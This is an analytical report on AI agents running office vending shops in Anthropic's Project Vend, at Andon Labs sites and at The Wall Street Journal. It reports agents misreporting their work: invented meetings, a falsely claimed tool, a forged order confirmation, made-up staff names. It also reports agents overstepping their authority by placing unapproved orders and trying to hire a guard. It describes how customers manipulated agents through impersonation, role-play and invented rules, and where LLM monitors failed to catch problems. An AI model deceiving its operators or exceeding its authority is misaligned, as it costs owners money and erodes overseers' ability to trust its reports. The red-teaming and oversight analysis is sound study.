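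Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes. According to the video transcribed by Learning Library, when people told the agent it hadn't been at the shop, it insisted that it had and that they had missed it. It also sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. Then it noticed it was April Fools' Day. In its notes, it described a meeting with security that never took place, where it supposedly learned that somebody had, as a joke, modified it to believe it was human. It gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop normally.

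Nobody has reported that the episode lost any money. The agent's correction skipped the lower levels of the scale, as it stopped the behaviour without ever acknowledging what had gone wrong. According to Anthropic's report, the agent realised the date for itself, but in the company's video someone points it out. Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the confusion or how the agent recovered.

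### Anthropic's diagnosis

Anthropic judged it very likely that many of the mistakes came from a lack of scaffolding, and it thought that Claude's helpfulness training had also contributed. It proposed firmer instructions, better search tools, regular structured reviews of the business, and customer relationship management (CRM) software, which would let the agent look up its past dealings with each customer. It described learning and memory as substantial challenges.

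Some of the tools' weakness may have been deliberate. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, Backlund says that Andon Labs kept the scaffolding light in its earlier simulated shop because it believed a generally intelligent model should not need specialised software to run such a simple business. If the office shop took the same approach at first, better tools could raise its profits without any improvement in the model's judgement.

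The table sets out which of the failures better records or tools would probably have prevented.

| Failure | What might have helped | Would it have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented payment account | The right account details in the system prompt | Very likely |
| Customers' made-up codes | A checkout that accepts only codes on a list | Yes, unless the agent adds codes on request |
| Cubes sold below cost | A supplier's price before any quote, and the purchase cost next to each item | In most cases |
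| Return of the discount codes | The new policy in the system prompt | Perhaps, if the agent followed it under pressure |
| Refused $100 offer | A list of open requests with the sums offered | Perhaps, though the agent already had the offer in front of it |
| Codes won by pleading, free items | A spending limit outside the agent's control | Records alone would not have helped |
| $3.00 Coke Zero | Nothing obvious, since a customer had supplied the facts | No |

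The agent promised a price for the cubes before it knew their cost. Even a perfect record of past purchases would not have included that cost, because the shop had never bought the cubes. The agent needed to ask the wholesaler before quoting a price.

Better records could make some of the pleading more effective. A customer who complains that a colleague got a discount is often telling the truth, and CRM software would confirm it. The agent would then have to refuse a request despite good evidence that it was fair, at least by the standard the agent had applied to the colleague.

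It also matters who keeps the records. After the April Fools' episode, the agent's notes included a meeting that had not happened, and more space for notes would have preserved that error too. A checkout log or a supplier's invoice is a safer record because the agent doesn't write it.

The explanation based on helpfulness fits the discounts and gifts well but the refused Irn-Bru offer badly, since the most helpful response to a customer willing to pay $100 for a drink is to sell it to them. That failure, like the one over Coke Zero, looks more like inattention to profit than kindness to customers. The next phase supports separating the two problems. Anthropic found that making the agent check prices and delivery times before it answered was among the most effective changes, but the agent was still eager to please, which made it an easy target for staff who set out to exploit it.

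Anthropic expected that better scaffolding and more capable models could fix or reduce many of the failures, and it considered AI middle managers "plausibly on the horizon". It thought such a manager would not have to be perfect to be adopted, only competitive with a person at a lower cost. This forecast comes from a company that sells the model, although Anthropic also said in the same report that it would not hire the agent to run a vending business.

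### One shop, unusual customers

These results come from one run of one model. In the simulated business that preceded the shop, every model had some runs that failed badly, so a second month with the same agent and shop might have ended quite differently.

Anthropic says that the agent did worse than one would expect of a human manager, but no human ran the shop under the same conditions for comparison. Backlund thinks any adult could run a vending machine. A person would probably have looked up the price of tungsten, but might also have struggled to make a profit if they dealt with customers only through Slack messages, competed with a fridge full of free drinks and served colleagues who were testing them.

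The customers were Anthropic's own staff. Willison concluded on the day the report appeared that they evidently could not be trusted not to trick the agent. Anthropic acknowledges that they were not typical customers and that they tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. The staff also knew it was an experiment and had more practice with language models than most office workers, so an ordinary office would probably have asked for fewer discounts.

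On the other hand, these customers mostly wanted to be amused. They took tungsten cubes and discounts, but the shop still had more than three-quarters of its money at the end. Since the agent gave one person 100% off, a customer who simply wanted the stock could have done far more damage.

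## Andon Labs' other office vending machines in 2025

By August 2025, Andon Labs was running seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Customers talked one of the agents into far bigger promises than any reported from Project Vend's first phase. It sold one customer $50,000 of shop credit for $1,000 and offered another a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. A person stepped in before the shop had to keep these promises, so it lost much less than it could have.

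### Seven machines and no profit

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers machines that ran on six language models and served more than 500 people. Sales totaled just over $14,000, about $2,000 per machine and $28 per customer. As in Anthropic's shop, the agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers and took requests on Slack. None made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly intervened. Without that help, the agents would presumably have done worse.

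On most days, people at each site tried several times to fool the agent. Andon Labs welcomes this as free safety testing and accepts that it makes the results less realistic, though its founders disagree about how much. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that a simulation is a better guide to how an agent would do if customers didn't know that a language model ran the machine. Backlund expects people to play tricks on any language model they can chat with. Customers of a shop that takes requests by chat would probably soon realize that they were talking to a language model, which supports Backlund's view.

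Backlund also observed that Claude usually resisted tricks of one or two messages but always gave in when somebody built up a story over ten or more. Petersson found Grok, xAI's model, harder to manipulate than Claude. Neither founder gave figures.

Andon Labs anonymised its examples and left out messages it considered irrelevant, so readers can't tell which office each one comes from. Some may come from Anthropic's Project Vend. In two of them, the agent works for a business called "Vendings and Stuff", a name that Anthropic says its own shopkeeper chose. One site also had an AI manager, as Anthropic's shop did in its second phase. But one of these two agents ran on gpt-oss-20b, a model from OpenAI, and Anthropic mentions only its own models. Andon Labs may have used the name at several sites or substituted it for the real name. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* places Andon Labs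 machines at OpenAI and xAI as well.

The incidents therefore don't independently confirm what happened at Anthropic. Andon Labs also chose which ones to publish, and it earns its money from the AI companies whose models it tests. Petersson conceded that publishing bad behaviour while keeping those companies as customers is "a tricky situation".

### Happy Hour

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models Anthropic's shop used in its second phase, announced a Happy Hour in which everything cost $1, including expensive special orders. A customer whom Andon Labs calls Mark found nothing he wanted in stock and asked if he could buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.

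Another customer, Ben, asked for 1,000 of those credits for $1,000. The agent thought he meant $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have cost the shop nothing. Ben told it to redo the maths, since 1,000 credits of $50 each come to $50,000. The agent accepted the new total and immediately agreed to sell him the $50,000 of credit for $1,000, calling the deal "an incredible business investment".

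The agent then took the $1,000 price of the credit out of Ben's new $50,000, so he paid nothing for it. The agent also subtracted $13 for his other Happy Hour orders and told him he had $48,987 left. Andon Labs describes this as a direct loss of $49,000.

The shop owed Ben that amount in goods and had nowhere near enough money to supply them. If he had been able to spend his credit during Happy Hour, when everything was $1, he could have ordered almost 49,000 items of any kind, which could have cost the shop more than the credit's face value.

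A customer called Adam asked whether a Cybertruck was on the menu. The agent said yes and added the truck to an order that already contained three tungsten cubes at $1 each and a $10 bundle, bringing the total to $14. Andon Labs says a human would never make such a mistake.

### How the agent came to cancel the orders

The agent didn't question the sale until someone, probably Craig, asked it whether Happy Hour was financially viable. Craig seems to have been a customer, and the agent described him as a trusted advisor. The agent then sent Andon Labs an urgent alert, putting the cost of the goods at about $493,345 and the revenue at $40. That cost is about 35 times the total sales of all seven machines. The agent asked whether it should revise the pending orders and how to weigh customer relationships against staying solvent. It eventually cancelled orders.

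The agent noticed the loss when prompted, then corrected it after asking its operator for help. Andon Labs doesn't reproduce its answer to the alert, so it is unclear whether the agent decided to cancel on its own or followed instructions. There is also no record of a later sale that would show whether the correction lasted.

The agent had set the $1 price and produced the cost figure soon after someone asked, so it could probably have compared the two before taking the first order. The question mattered because it prompted the agent to compare them before the goods were delivered, whereas Freysa's payout left no time for such a check.

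In the alert, the agent also wrongly counted Ben's $1,000 as a "major cash injection", although he had paid with credit. It gave the shop's balance as about $1,001 and warned that the shop risked bankruptcy without his investment. If the $1,001 included his $1,000, the shop really had about $1. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that the agent's bank account is only an entry in Andon Labs' database. An order recorded as paid might therefore raise the balance without any money arriving.

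The agent had therefore registered the loss using faulty books, which could have led to another loss. It believed the credit deal was keeping the shop in business, so it had a reason to keep that deal while cancelling others. If Ben had asked for a refund, the agent's records would have supported giving him $1,000 he had never paid. Andon Labs mentions the cancelled orders but not what happened to the credit.

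### Scores that a customer asked for

Throughout Happy Hour, the agent began its replies to customers with two scores out of ten, one for trust and one for "business". A customer had asked it to include them in every message. The agent gave Mark nine for both when he asked about credit. It gave Ben ten for both when he proposed his deal, and kept his scores at ten after his correction turned the deal into a giveaway.

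Andon Labs thought the agent gave far more weight to these scores than to profit. The alert supports this view, because the agent listed "massive customer loyalty and trust (9-10/10 ratings)" first under the results of Happy Hour, ahead of the cost of nearly half a million dollars. The agent had given those ratings itself, to people who were asking it for things, and then cited them as evidence that the sale had gone well.

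A trust score gives an agent a target, even though asking for one seems harmless compared with asking for a discount. The easiest way to win a customer's trust is to say yes. Staff at Anthropic made a similar request when they persuaded their shopkeeper to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off, but that gave it nothing to aim for. The agent also kept reading the scores because they appeared in one message after another. The scores may have made matters worse, but they can't be the whole explanation, since Claudius gave away cubes and discounts in Project Vend's first phase without them.

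An operator could try to make better use of the same effect, for instance by having the software show the expected profit or loss at the top of every order. Adam's $14 order would then have shown an expected loss of tens of thousands of dollars.

### Reminders as a counterweight

Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking it to think hard about whether its plans were feasible was an "effective counterweight" to customers' requests. It says that these reminders can come from its own staff or from well-meaning customers. This is the company's general impression, and its only example is the question about Happy Hour. It doesn't report how often reminders work or how long their effect lasts. Claudius was offering discount codes again within days of agreeing to drop them, which suggests that the effect can be short.

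It's a little surprising that reminders work, because agents like these already have the goal in their instructions, as Claudius did. Andon Labs says its agents also commonly gave discounts after being explicitly told not to. If those instructions were in the system prompt, which is always in context, forgetting can't explain the discounts. Perhaps a long run of recent, friendly messages from customers influences the agents more than the instructions do. A reminder would then help by repeating the owner's goal in a recent message.

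The agent's tendency to agree with people could produce the same result. It gave up a fair trade for a ruinous one when Ben objected to its maths, and it took up the concern just as readily when somebody questioned the sale. If reminders work this way, they add the owner's view to the conversation without making the agent any better at protecting money, so somebody has to keep reminding it for as long as customers keep asking.

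Software could easily send the reminders automatically, before every sale if necessary. But the person who asked about Happy Hour also noticed that this sale made no sense, and said so while the agent could still cancel the orders. An automatic reminder would reach the agent whether or not anything was wrong, so the agent would have to find the problem by itself. Given trust scores of nine and ten, it might well have replied that business was excellent.

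### The $5 MacBooks

Reminders from staff help only if the agent can identify the staff. At one site, the software that connected the agents to Slack showed them only each user's name, so they could hardly distinguish two people with the same name. Some customers discovered this, created a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's, and then convinced the agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each.

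No one got a laptop, because a person still had to complete every purchase and nobody placed the order. Andon Labs gives no sign that the agent noticed or corrected the problem.

Andon Labs classes this as a failure of the scaffolding. That's fair, since an agent ought to listen to its operator and this one had too little information to recognise an impostor. Showing it a unique identifier for each user would fix that. But a sensible shopkeeper would have asked even a genuine employee why the company wanted to sell laptops for $5.

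Human approval worked here because the shop had to buy the MacBooks before it could lose money on them, and because the price was absurd. Approving purchases doesn't protect goods already in the machine, and it's a weak defence against ordinary bad purchases. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that staff reviewed big purchases but were lenient about them. He said they would refuse, for example, a 10-inch titanium cube for about $6,000, ordered by an agent that someone had thoroughly manipulated.

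A fixed spending limit can prevent an overdraft but still let an agent spend nearly all its money. Petersson described an agent with roughly $1,600 that tried to buy five items at around $500 each. When the software rejected the order for lack of funds, the agent bought three instead, which left it with about $100. It seems to have treated the limit as the amount it could spend.

People also checked the agents' emails, the first place Backlund would put human review. A customer who claimed a budget of $1 million asked an agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent wrote an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some, but a reviewer stopped it.

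Andon Labs plans to keep a person involved in high-stakes actions until it is certain that its models and controls can withstand such attempts. It eventually wants to build organisations that run safely without people in the loop. Backlund reasons that agents may become a thousand times faster than humans, and that companies will then have little incentive to wait for human approval. As a first step, he expects to give the agents a spending limit and see what happens. A limit would cap the damage from another MacBook order, but an agent that thinks its operator wants cheap laptops could keep buying until it reached the limit.

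### What the monitoring could catch

Andon Labs' staff follow almost every conversation with customers on Slack. They can't also read all of the agents' reasoning, tool calls and messages to one another, so the company uses other language models to monitor these. Some of these oversight agents work in real time. To save money, the company gives each one only a short window of messages. The windows overlap so that related messages are less likely to be separated. A short window often has too little context to show whether a statement is true, so the company also periodically exports the history in longer overlapping chunks. It then uses a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering, to check them for misbehaviour.

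These systems were not designed to find bad deals. The real-time agents have instructions to report clear misalignment and obviously harmful content, which do not include selling a snack below cost. The later review covers more, but it may come too late to reverse a sale. Andon Labs does not credit either system with discovering Happy Hour.

In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson described the monitoring's first results as "nothing concerning". When Andon Labs (2025) released the findings, it reported "deliberate deception, extreme sycophancy, and alarmingly exaggerated language". The two descriptions may mainly reflect different standards for what is concerning. Backlund said in the same interview that the agents readily agreed to discounts, and that one had forged an order confirmation after staff caught it lying about an order.

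The agents also receive a scheduled daily prompt to reflect on their goals and actions. They can keep notes that Andon Labs tells them no one else can see, although the company reads them. Andon Labs says it uses both methods to expose what the agents are trying to do, but a daily reflection might also lead an agent to notice that it is losing money.

There is no published evidence that the agents' daily reflections ever caught a loss. None of the eight examples in the *Safety Report* shows an agent finding one that way, and in the one example where an agent added up its losses, a person had just asked about them. The reflections could still have prevented smaller losses that never became incidents. Andon Labs could find out by checking whether agents first mentioned each loss in a reflection or after somebody's remark.

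A reflection also depends on the agent's account of its own business, which was often inaccurate. An agent running on GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts and left the final click to a person. Backlund challenged it repeatedly and threatened to replace its model or shut it down. It never admitted that it had invented the tool, but it promised to stop preparing the carts, which it had never prepared. Read alone, that promise would look like a correction. The agent running on gpt-oss-20b told Petersson that a pricing team reviewed every price change and, when he asked, gave him the names of four people who didn't exist.

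Thinking about a problem also doesn't help an agent that can't act on it. At the site with an AI manager, customers once asked for refunds, which Andon Labs staff issue by hand, but the staff didn't respond for a while. The AI manager wrote at length in its reasoning about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created many useless notes and tasks.

Monitoring had not become much more systematic by June 2026. Backlund told Latent Space that the team skimmed the logs, occasionally had models read them, and was "probably missing some things".

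## Project Vend, second phase

Anthropic reports that by December 2025, weeks with a negative margin had largely disappeared at its shop, which had grown from one fridge to machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The agent, still nicknamed Claudius, had become much better at ordinary sales, but staff could still trick it, and in most of the published cases a person had to step in.

### What the operators changed

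Anthropic and Andon Labs replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, rewrote the agent's instructions, and gave it more tools. They added no software to screen customers' messages for manipulation.

Several of the tools gave the agent facts that it had previously lacked or had to remember. The inventory system always displayed what the shop had paid for each item, and CRM software tracked customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. The agent could use a web browser to check prices and delivery times on suppliers' sites. It could also set itself reminders and send customers payment links. The links let it collect payment before ordering, which protects the shop from people who request something expensive and never pay.

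Good records of past dealings let an agent check whether it made the promises a customer says it did. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, says a colleague tricked the agent out of $200 by claiming that it had already promised him a discount. Graham doesn't say when this happened. It may have been after the first phase, because the shop lost only about $200 in that whole phase, and most of that loss seems to have come from tungsten cubes.

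The operators also split the agent into several copies that worked in parallel. Backlund told Latent Space that a single agent had been switching between as many as ten Slack conversations, each about a different order. In the second phase, each copy had only its own conversation in its context window, and the copies shared a little memory. To customers, they still appeared to be one shopkeeper. But one copy may not have a record of what another has promised, which makes shared records more important.

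A separate agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. Anthropic considers it a success, partly because it had a clearly different job from Claudius, which could then concentrate on food and drink. The operators also gave Claudius a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash, but this was much less successful.

### The results and the missing figures

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of weekly profits. The shop lost a lot of money in April and May 2025 and made a profit every week from October. The chart combines all the locations, so a profit in one city could hide a loss in another.

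Anthropic gives no totals for sales, profit, refunds or store credit. It also doesn't say whether the profits account for the cost of running the models or the time people spent restocking shelves and fixing problems. For example, a shop that earns $50 a week on snacks loses money if it needs two hours of work a week at $30 an hour.

Some products still lost money. According to The Decoder, stress balls with Anthropic's logo had a margin of over 40%, while hats with the shop's own brand sold at a 50% loss. If that is a percentage of the sale price, a hat that cost $15 sold for $10. Anthropic says it is not entirely sure why the hats were so cheap. It reports no sign that any of the agents noticed the loss, although the shop's software displayed the cost of its stock. On the published evidence, this loss therefore stays at the bottom of the scale.

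Even some of the tungsten cubes became profitable. Making a profit on them got much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes itself. If the shop didn't have to pay for the machine, its books overstate the profit on the cubes.

### The manager's instructions

Petersson told Latent Space that Claudius wasn't prioritizing money, so Andon Labs set up a second agent, Seymour Cash, and prompted it as strongly as possible to put profit first. Seymour Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report to it on Slack.

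In a message that Anthropic reproduces, the manager congratulates Claudius on revenue of $408.75, 208% of the target, and sets a revenue goal of $15,000 for the third quarter. That goal is more than the total of about $14,000 that Andon Labs' seven machines had taken in by August.

The manager wrote that revenue so far was $2,649.20 and that $12,287.25 remained. The second figure is $63.55 too low, because $15,000 less $2,649.20 is $12,350.80. It would be correct for revenue of $2,712.75, which suggests that the manager may have mixed numbers from two different times. The mistake is small, but the operators had added this agent to look after the shop's finances.

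The choice of target matters more, because an agent can increase revenue by selling $20 cubes for $15. But the same message also sets a minimum margin of 50%, so an item that costs $5 must sell for at least $10. The shop evidently didn't follow this rule, given the price of the hats, and even the popular stress balls may have sold at too low a margin.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Anthropic had hoped the manager would fix these problems. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled over the same period.

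The measured loss from discounts can fall because the agent gives refunds instead. Suppose a customer complains about a $20 order. If the agent gives 10% off, the shop loses $2 and the sale counts as discounted. If the agent charges full price and later refunds it, the shop loses $20, no discount appears in the statistics, and a customer who keeps the goods has received them for free.

Anthropic reports only how much these counts changed, and the overall effect depends on how much each kind of concession originally cost. The amounts below are invented, but they change by the reported proportions.

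| Concession | Weekly cost before | Weekly cost after |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts | $200 | $40 |
| Free items | $100 | $50 |
| Refunds | $100 | $300 |
| Store credit | $50 | $100 |
| Total | $450 | $490 |

In this example, discounts and free items together fall by 70%, but the shop gives away $40 more than before. If refunds had started at $50 a week, the total would have fallen from $400 to $340. In general, if the average size of each concession stays the same, the shop gives away less only when 0.8D + 0.5G is greater than 2R + C, where D, G, R and C are the original weekly costs of discounts, gifts, refunds and credit. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to check this.

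Some of the extra refunds may have been reasonable. Once the shop began taking payment before ordering, a customer whose order failed would be owed a refund, whereas previously they would not have paid. New locations and higher sales would also increase the number of refunds, and Anthropic doesn't give the number per sale. Still, Anthropic describes the refunds and credits as replacing discounts, so it evidently regards many of them as concessions.

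Store credit is the hardest to value. A $10 credit costs the shop only $5 if the customer spends it on goods with a 50% margin, and nothing if the customer forgets about it. But the shop bears any cost later, when the agent may no longer connect it with the decision to grant the credit. Another of Andon Labs' agents showed during Happy Hour how large such a debt can become.

### Why the manager usually agreed

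Seymour Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with a customer and approved about eight times as many, roughly 89% of those it decided. Some of the customers whose requests were approved surely had a good case. The refusals may have saved money if Claudius would otherwise have said yes. But Claudius may equally have forwarded customer requests that it would have refused on its own.

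Backlund said that in a typical exchange, the manager would start out strict about margins. Claudius would reply that this customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and the manager would make an exception. After enough messages, the two usually came to agree.

Anthropic points out that Claudius and its manager ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. A second check is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose Claudius accepts 20% of unjustified requests, and a manager with independent judgement also accepts 20% of the ones it receives. Only 4% get through. If the same stories persuade both agents, close to 20% get through, and the manager adds very little. A different system prompt can make the manager stricter, but it doesn't change the training that made the model agreeable.

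The manager also heard each case from Claudius, which was often already on the customer's side. If a customer had invented an excuse, it would reach the manager in a colleague's report, and the manager would have less chance to question it than Claudius had. A manager built on another company's model would have this problem too, though it might find different stories convincing. Petersson said he didn't know whether other models would have behaved the same way. He guessed that both agents were still helpful assistants "deep down", and that this came out when they talked for hours and their context windows filled up with their own messages instead of news from outside.

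Some of those conversations lasted all night and had little to do with the shop. In one message, the manager celebrated "eternal transcendence" and a business that had gone from nothing to $527, with an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", although the shop had sites on two continents at most. Claudius replied that this was perfect. Messages like these don't help either agent tell whether the business is losing money. Anthropic eventually reduced the rambling with more forceful prompts.

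In November 2025, Graham presented the manager to CBS News as the solution to the staff's scams. A month later, Anthropic wrote that the shop may have started to make money despite its manager, an assessment that fits the record better.

### Procedures

Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was forcing Claudius to follow procedures, such as checking the price and delivery time of a new product before it answered. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but both were more realistic. In a message that Graham showed CBS News, one employee asked why 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a chewy sweet, had cost $15.

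Looking up a supplier's price gives the agent a fact from outside the conversation, which neither the customer's story nor the agent's own tendency to help can easily change. The manager, by contrast, mostly gave it a second opinion on the facts it already had. The agent also makes the same check on every new request, so it doesn't need to suspect that anything is wrong.

Anthropic compares procedures to institutional memory, which lets new employees avoid their predecessors' mistakes. The comparison suits a language model well, because after a loss on a tungsten cube, operators can give a new rule to every copy of the agent, including those that have never sold one. However, the operators learned from the loss, so a shop that avoids losses this way provides little evidence that its agent would notice one.

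Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish The Decoder's conclusion that structure contributed more to the shop's profits than raw intelligence did. Anthropic gives no figures for the effect of the procedures alone, and it contrasts them with the disappointing manager but doesn't measure them against the newer models.

### Too many changes at once

Products and locations changed along with the model, tools and prompts, which makes it even harder to say how much any one change achieved. Anthropic says there was no clean break between the two phases. Steady profits began in October, just after the release of Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, but by then the operators had also changed many other things. The 80% fall in discounts is also hard to attribute, because Anthropic reports it as the change after the manager arrived but also credits better prompts with reducing unwise discounts.

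Anthropic's staff had also grown tired of asking for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. If staff make half as many requests and the agent grants the same share of them, it gives half as many discounts even though its judgement hasn't improved. A count of requests would help to separate the effect of fewer requests from that of better judgement, but Anthropic hasn't published one.

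The operators ran several machines at once, so they could have left one without a manager, or kept the old model on another, and compared the results. They did something somewhat similar when they let Wall Street Journal reporters try both setups. However, the reporters staged what the Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, called a "boardroom coup" against the AI manager, which tested its resistance to attack more than its effect on profits.

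### The onion contract

A product engineer asked whether the shop would agree to sell a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were enthusiastic. The manager found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, took the middle of the range and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65, or $260 in all. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop the difference.

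The shop would therefore have been betting that the price wouldn't rise, without ever handling any onions. If the price reached $1.00 a pound, the shop would owe 400 × $0.35, or $140, about a third of the daily revenue that the manager had praised. At $0.50 it would receive $60. It could gain at most $260, if onions became free, but its possible loss had no limit. It charged nothing for taking this risk. The manager called the idea "Brilliant!", although its margin rule would have required a price of $1.30 a pound for onions that cost the shop $0.65.

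The agents had done some research, and the manager planned to get exact quotes before settling the price. But checking prices couldn't show them that the shop had no reason to make such a bet.

Another employee then told the agents that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 prohibits contracts of this kind. According to Anthropic, the manager cancelled the plan as readily as the agents had taken it up, apologised for its "overreach" and promised to stick to legal sourcing. The Act bans onion futures traded on or under the rules of a board of trade (an organised exchange), so it's debatable whether it covers a private deal in an office.

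On the scale, this is a correction made after a human's remark, without registering the loss. The manager gave a legal reason and, in the messages Anthropic quotes, never acknowledged that the shop could have lost money, so a similar bet on garlic might well have gone ahead.

### The security guard

An employee told Claudius that several people had taken things from the fridge without paying. The agent asked what was missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, though it had no way to identify them. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour.

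California's minimum wage was $16.50 an hour at the time. Even at the illegal wage, an eight-hour shift would have cost $80. To cover that, the guard would have had to prevent the theft of about 27 cans of Coke Zero a day at the first phase's price of $3.00. Another employee pointed out that the agent had no authority to hire anyone and that the pay was too low. The agent backed down and said the CEO would have had to approve it anyway.

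The agent learned of the reported thefts only because a customer told it, and nothing it proposed would have recovered the money. Anthropic does not mention any attempt to compare stock with sales, which might have shown whether the thefts had happened. Paying a guard in response would have created a new loss, but a person prevented this before the shop had spent anything.

### The election

Claudius held a staff vote to name the manager before it started work. Petersson recalls that one employee proposed "Jimmy Apples" and convinced Claudius that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had reported that every Apple employee backed the name. Claudius added 164,000 votes. According to Anthropic, another employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. The employee then asked to change the name to "Big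 Mihir", and Claudius later announced that Mihir had become chief executive.

Accounts of how this ended differ. Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take back control and give the job to Seymour Cash. Petersson says the human chief executive resigned the next day. Both could be true, and neither says Claudius ended it. The Decoder says Claudius took power away from Seymour Cash, but in Anthropic's account the overseers had only planned to give Seymour Cash the role at that point.

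Nobody reports that the shop lost money over this. The danger was that the chief executive's role later included approving all of the shop's financial decisions, so a customer who voted himself into it could approve his own discounts. The agent accepted a claim about the past without checking it, the same weakness that had cost the shop $200. Software that counted one vote per Slack account would have prevented this.

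### The gold bars

Some employees tried to buy gold bars from the shop below market price to resell them. Anthropic doesn't say whether they succeeded, so the attempt can't be placed on the scale.

Gold would be a harsher test than tungsten. Most people want only one novelty cube, however cheap it is, but anyone who can buy gold at 10% below the market price has a reason to keep buying until the shop runs out of money. The new tools would help, because the price of gold is easy to look up and the agent could see what it had paid. Requiring payment in advance wouldn't help, because such a customer would pay willingly. Humans still reviewed the agent's purchase requests, and one of them would probably have questioned an order for gold.

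### The shop in 2026

By June 2026 the shop was running on a newer Sonnet model. Backlund told Latent Space that Claudius had become better at avoiding prices that were too low, so it had less need for a strict manager. Seymour Cash had taken over new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests. This resembles the division of labour that Anthropic thought had worked well with Clothius.

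The agents could also buy things from sites such as Amazon by themselves. In one case, which involved no deception by a customer, the manager told Claudius not to place an order because the manager would place it. Claudius had already started the checkout and read the message only after finishing. The manager complained that this was the third time Claudius had disobeyed. Backlund doesn't say whether a person still had to approve such purchases. If not, the shop had lost the check that stopped the $5 MacBooks at another Andon Labs site.

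In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Petersson says that the machine was doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that after a year he doubted humans could do much better. He gives no figures, and his company built the system. Six months after the launch would be the autumn of 2025, but in December Anthropic wrote that its agents still needed a great deal of human support, some of it to rescue them from customers.

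Petersson was speaking at a conference for which another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, had bought supplies. About 25 journalists at Fortune had tried to make it misbehave beforehand. It refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery meant to make a request look official. That is encouraging, though Claudius had also refused orders for sensitive items when it was giving away tungsten cubes. Vendo did worse at keeping accurate records. With dozens of requests arriving at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made, and it ended up ordering everything the night before the conference.

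## The Wall Street Journal newsroom machine

In November 2025, about six months before Fortune's journalists tested Vendo, reporters at The Wall Street Journal got a machine. They talked its agent into giving away nearly all the stock. The operators then installed a newer version of the agent, which started charging again, but within two weeks the reporters were getting everything free again. Of all the shops, this one has the best-documented case of an agent giving away stock, being corrected and then relapsing.

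### A cabinet on the honour system

By that autumn Anthropic's staff had largely stopped trying to trick Claudius because the novelty had worn off. Their tricks had served as red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. To get more red teaming, Anthropic let the Journal's reporters try the setups from both phases of Project Vend in a setting the company didn't control. Joanna Stern, then a technology columnist at the paper, looked after the machine and wrote the main account, which To Vima republished.

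Andon Labs supplied a cabinet with a fridge attached and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so the shop relied on customers' honesty and on a camera that Stern bolted to the top. She also received the deliveries, filled the shelves and logged what was on them. The agent had only the information that people gave it or entered into the system, so if somebody took a bag of chips without paying, its records would still show the bag on the shelf.

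The agent's instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products, as in Anthropic's first shop. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that the agent started with $1,000 and at first needed a person's approval to buy anything, but could later place orders of up to $80 by itself.

### The first week

The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model that had sold tungsten cubes at a loss. It followed its rules strictly while only a handful of people could write to it. According to Wilkins, it told one journalist that it would not order PlayStation 5s "under any conditions". Stern later opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 colleagues.

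Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours trying to convince the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. After they had exchanged more than 140 messages, the agent announced a temporary "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" in which everything would be free. Stern writes that this was meant to last a day, but the announcement that Wilkins quotes limits it to two hours on a Monday.

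Rob Barry, the Journal's director of data journalism, got the agent to drop the time limit. He told it that it had broken a Journal rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging. He had invented the rule, and even a real one would only have been a reason to keep names out of the chat, not to change the price of snacks. The agent set every price to zero.

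Around the same time, the agent agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", along with a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. It also offered to buy stun guns and cigarettes. One morning Stern found a colleague searching beside the machine for cash the agent claimed to have left there.

Neither Stern nor Wilkins describes the first version mentioning its losses or trying to restore prices, so the loss stays at the bottom of the scale. The agent almost certainly had the relevant facts, since it had set the prices to zero itself, but without sensors it may not have known how quickly the shelves were emptying.

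### Who approved the PlayStation

A PlayStation 5 cost roughly $500, far more than the agent could spend alone under either purchasing rule. If Wilkins has the rules right, a person must have approved the order. Stern writes that Claudius approved it, and no account names a human who did. That person most likely worked at Andon Labs, which handled the entire setup and whose staff placed orders for its other machines. The fish and the wine may each have cost less than $80. If so, the agent could have bought them without asking, provided it was already allowed to make such purchases alone.

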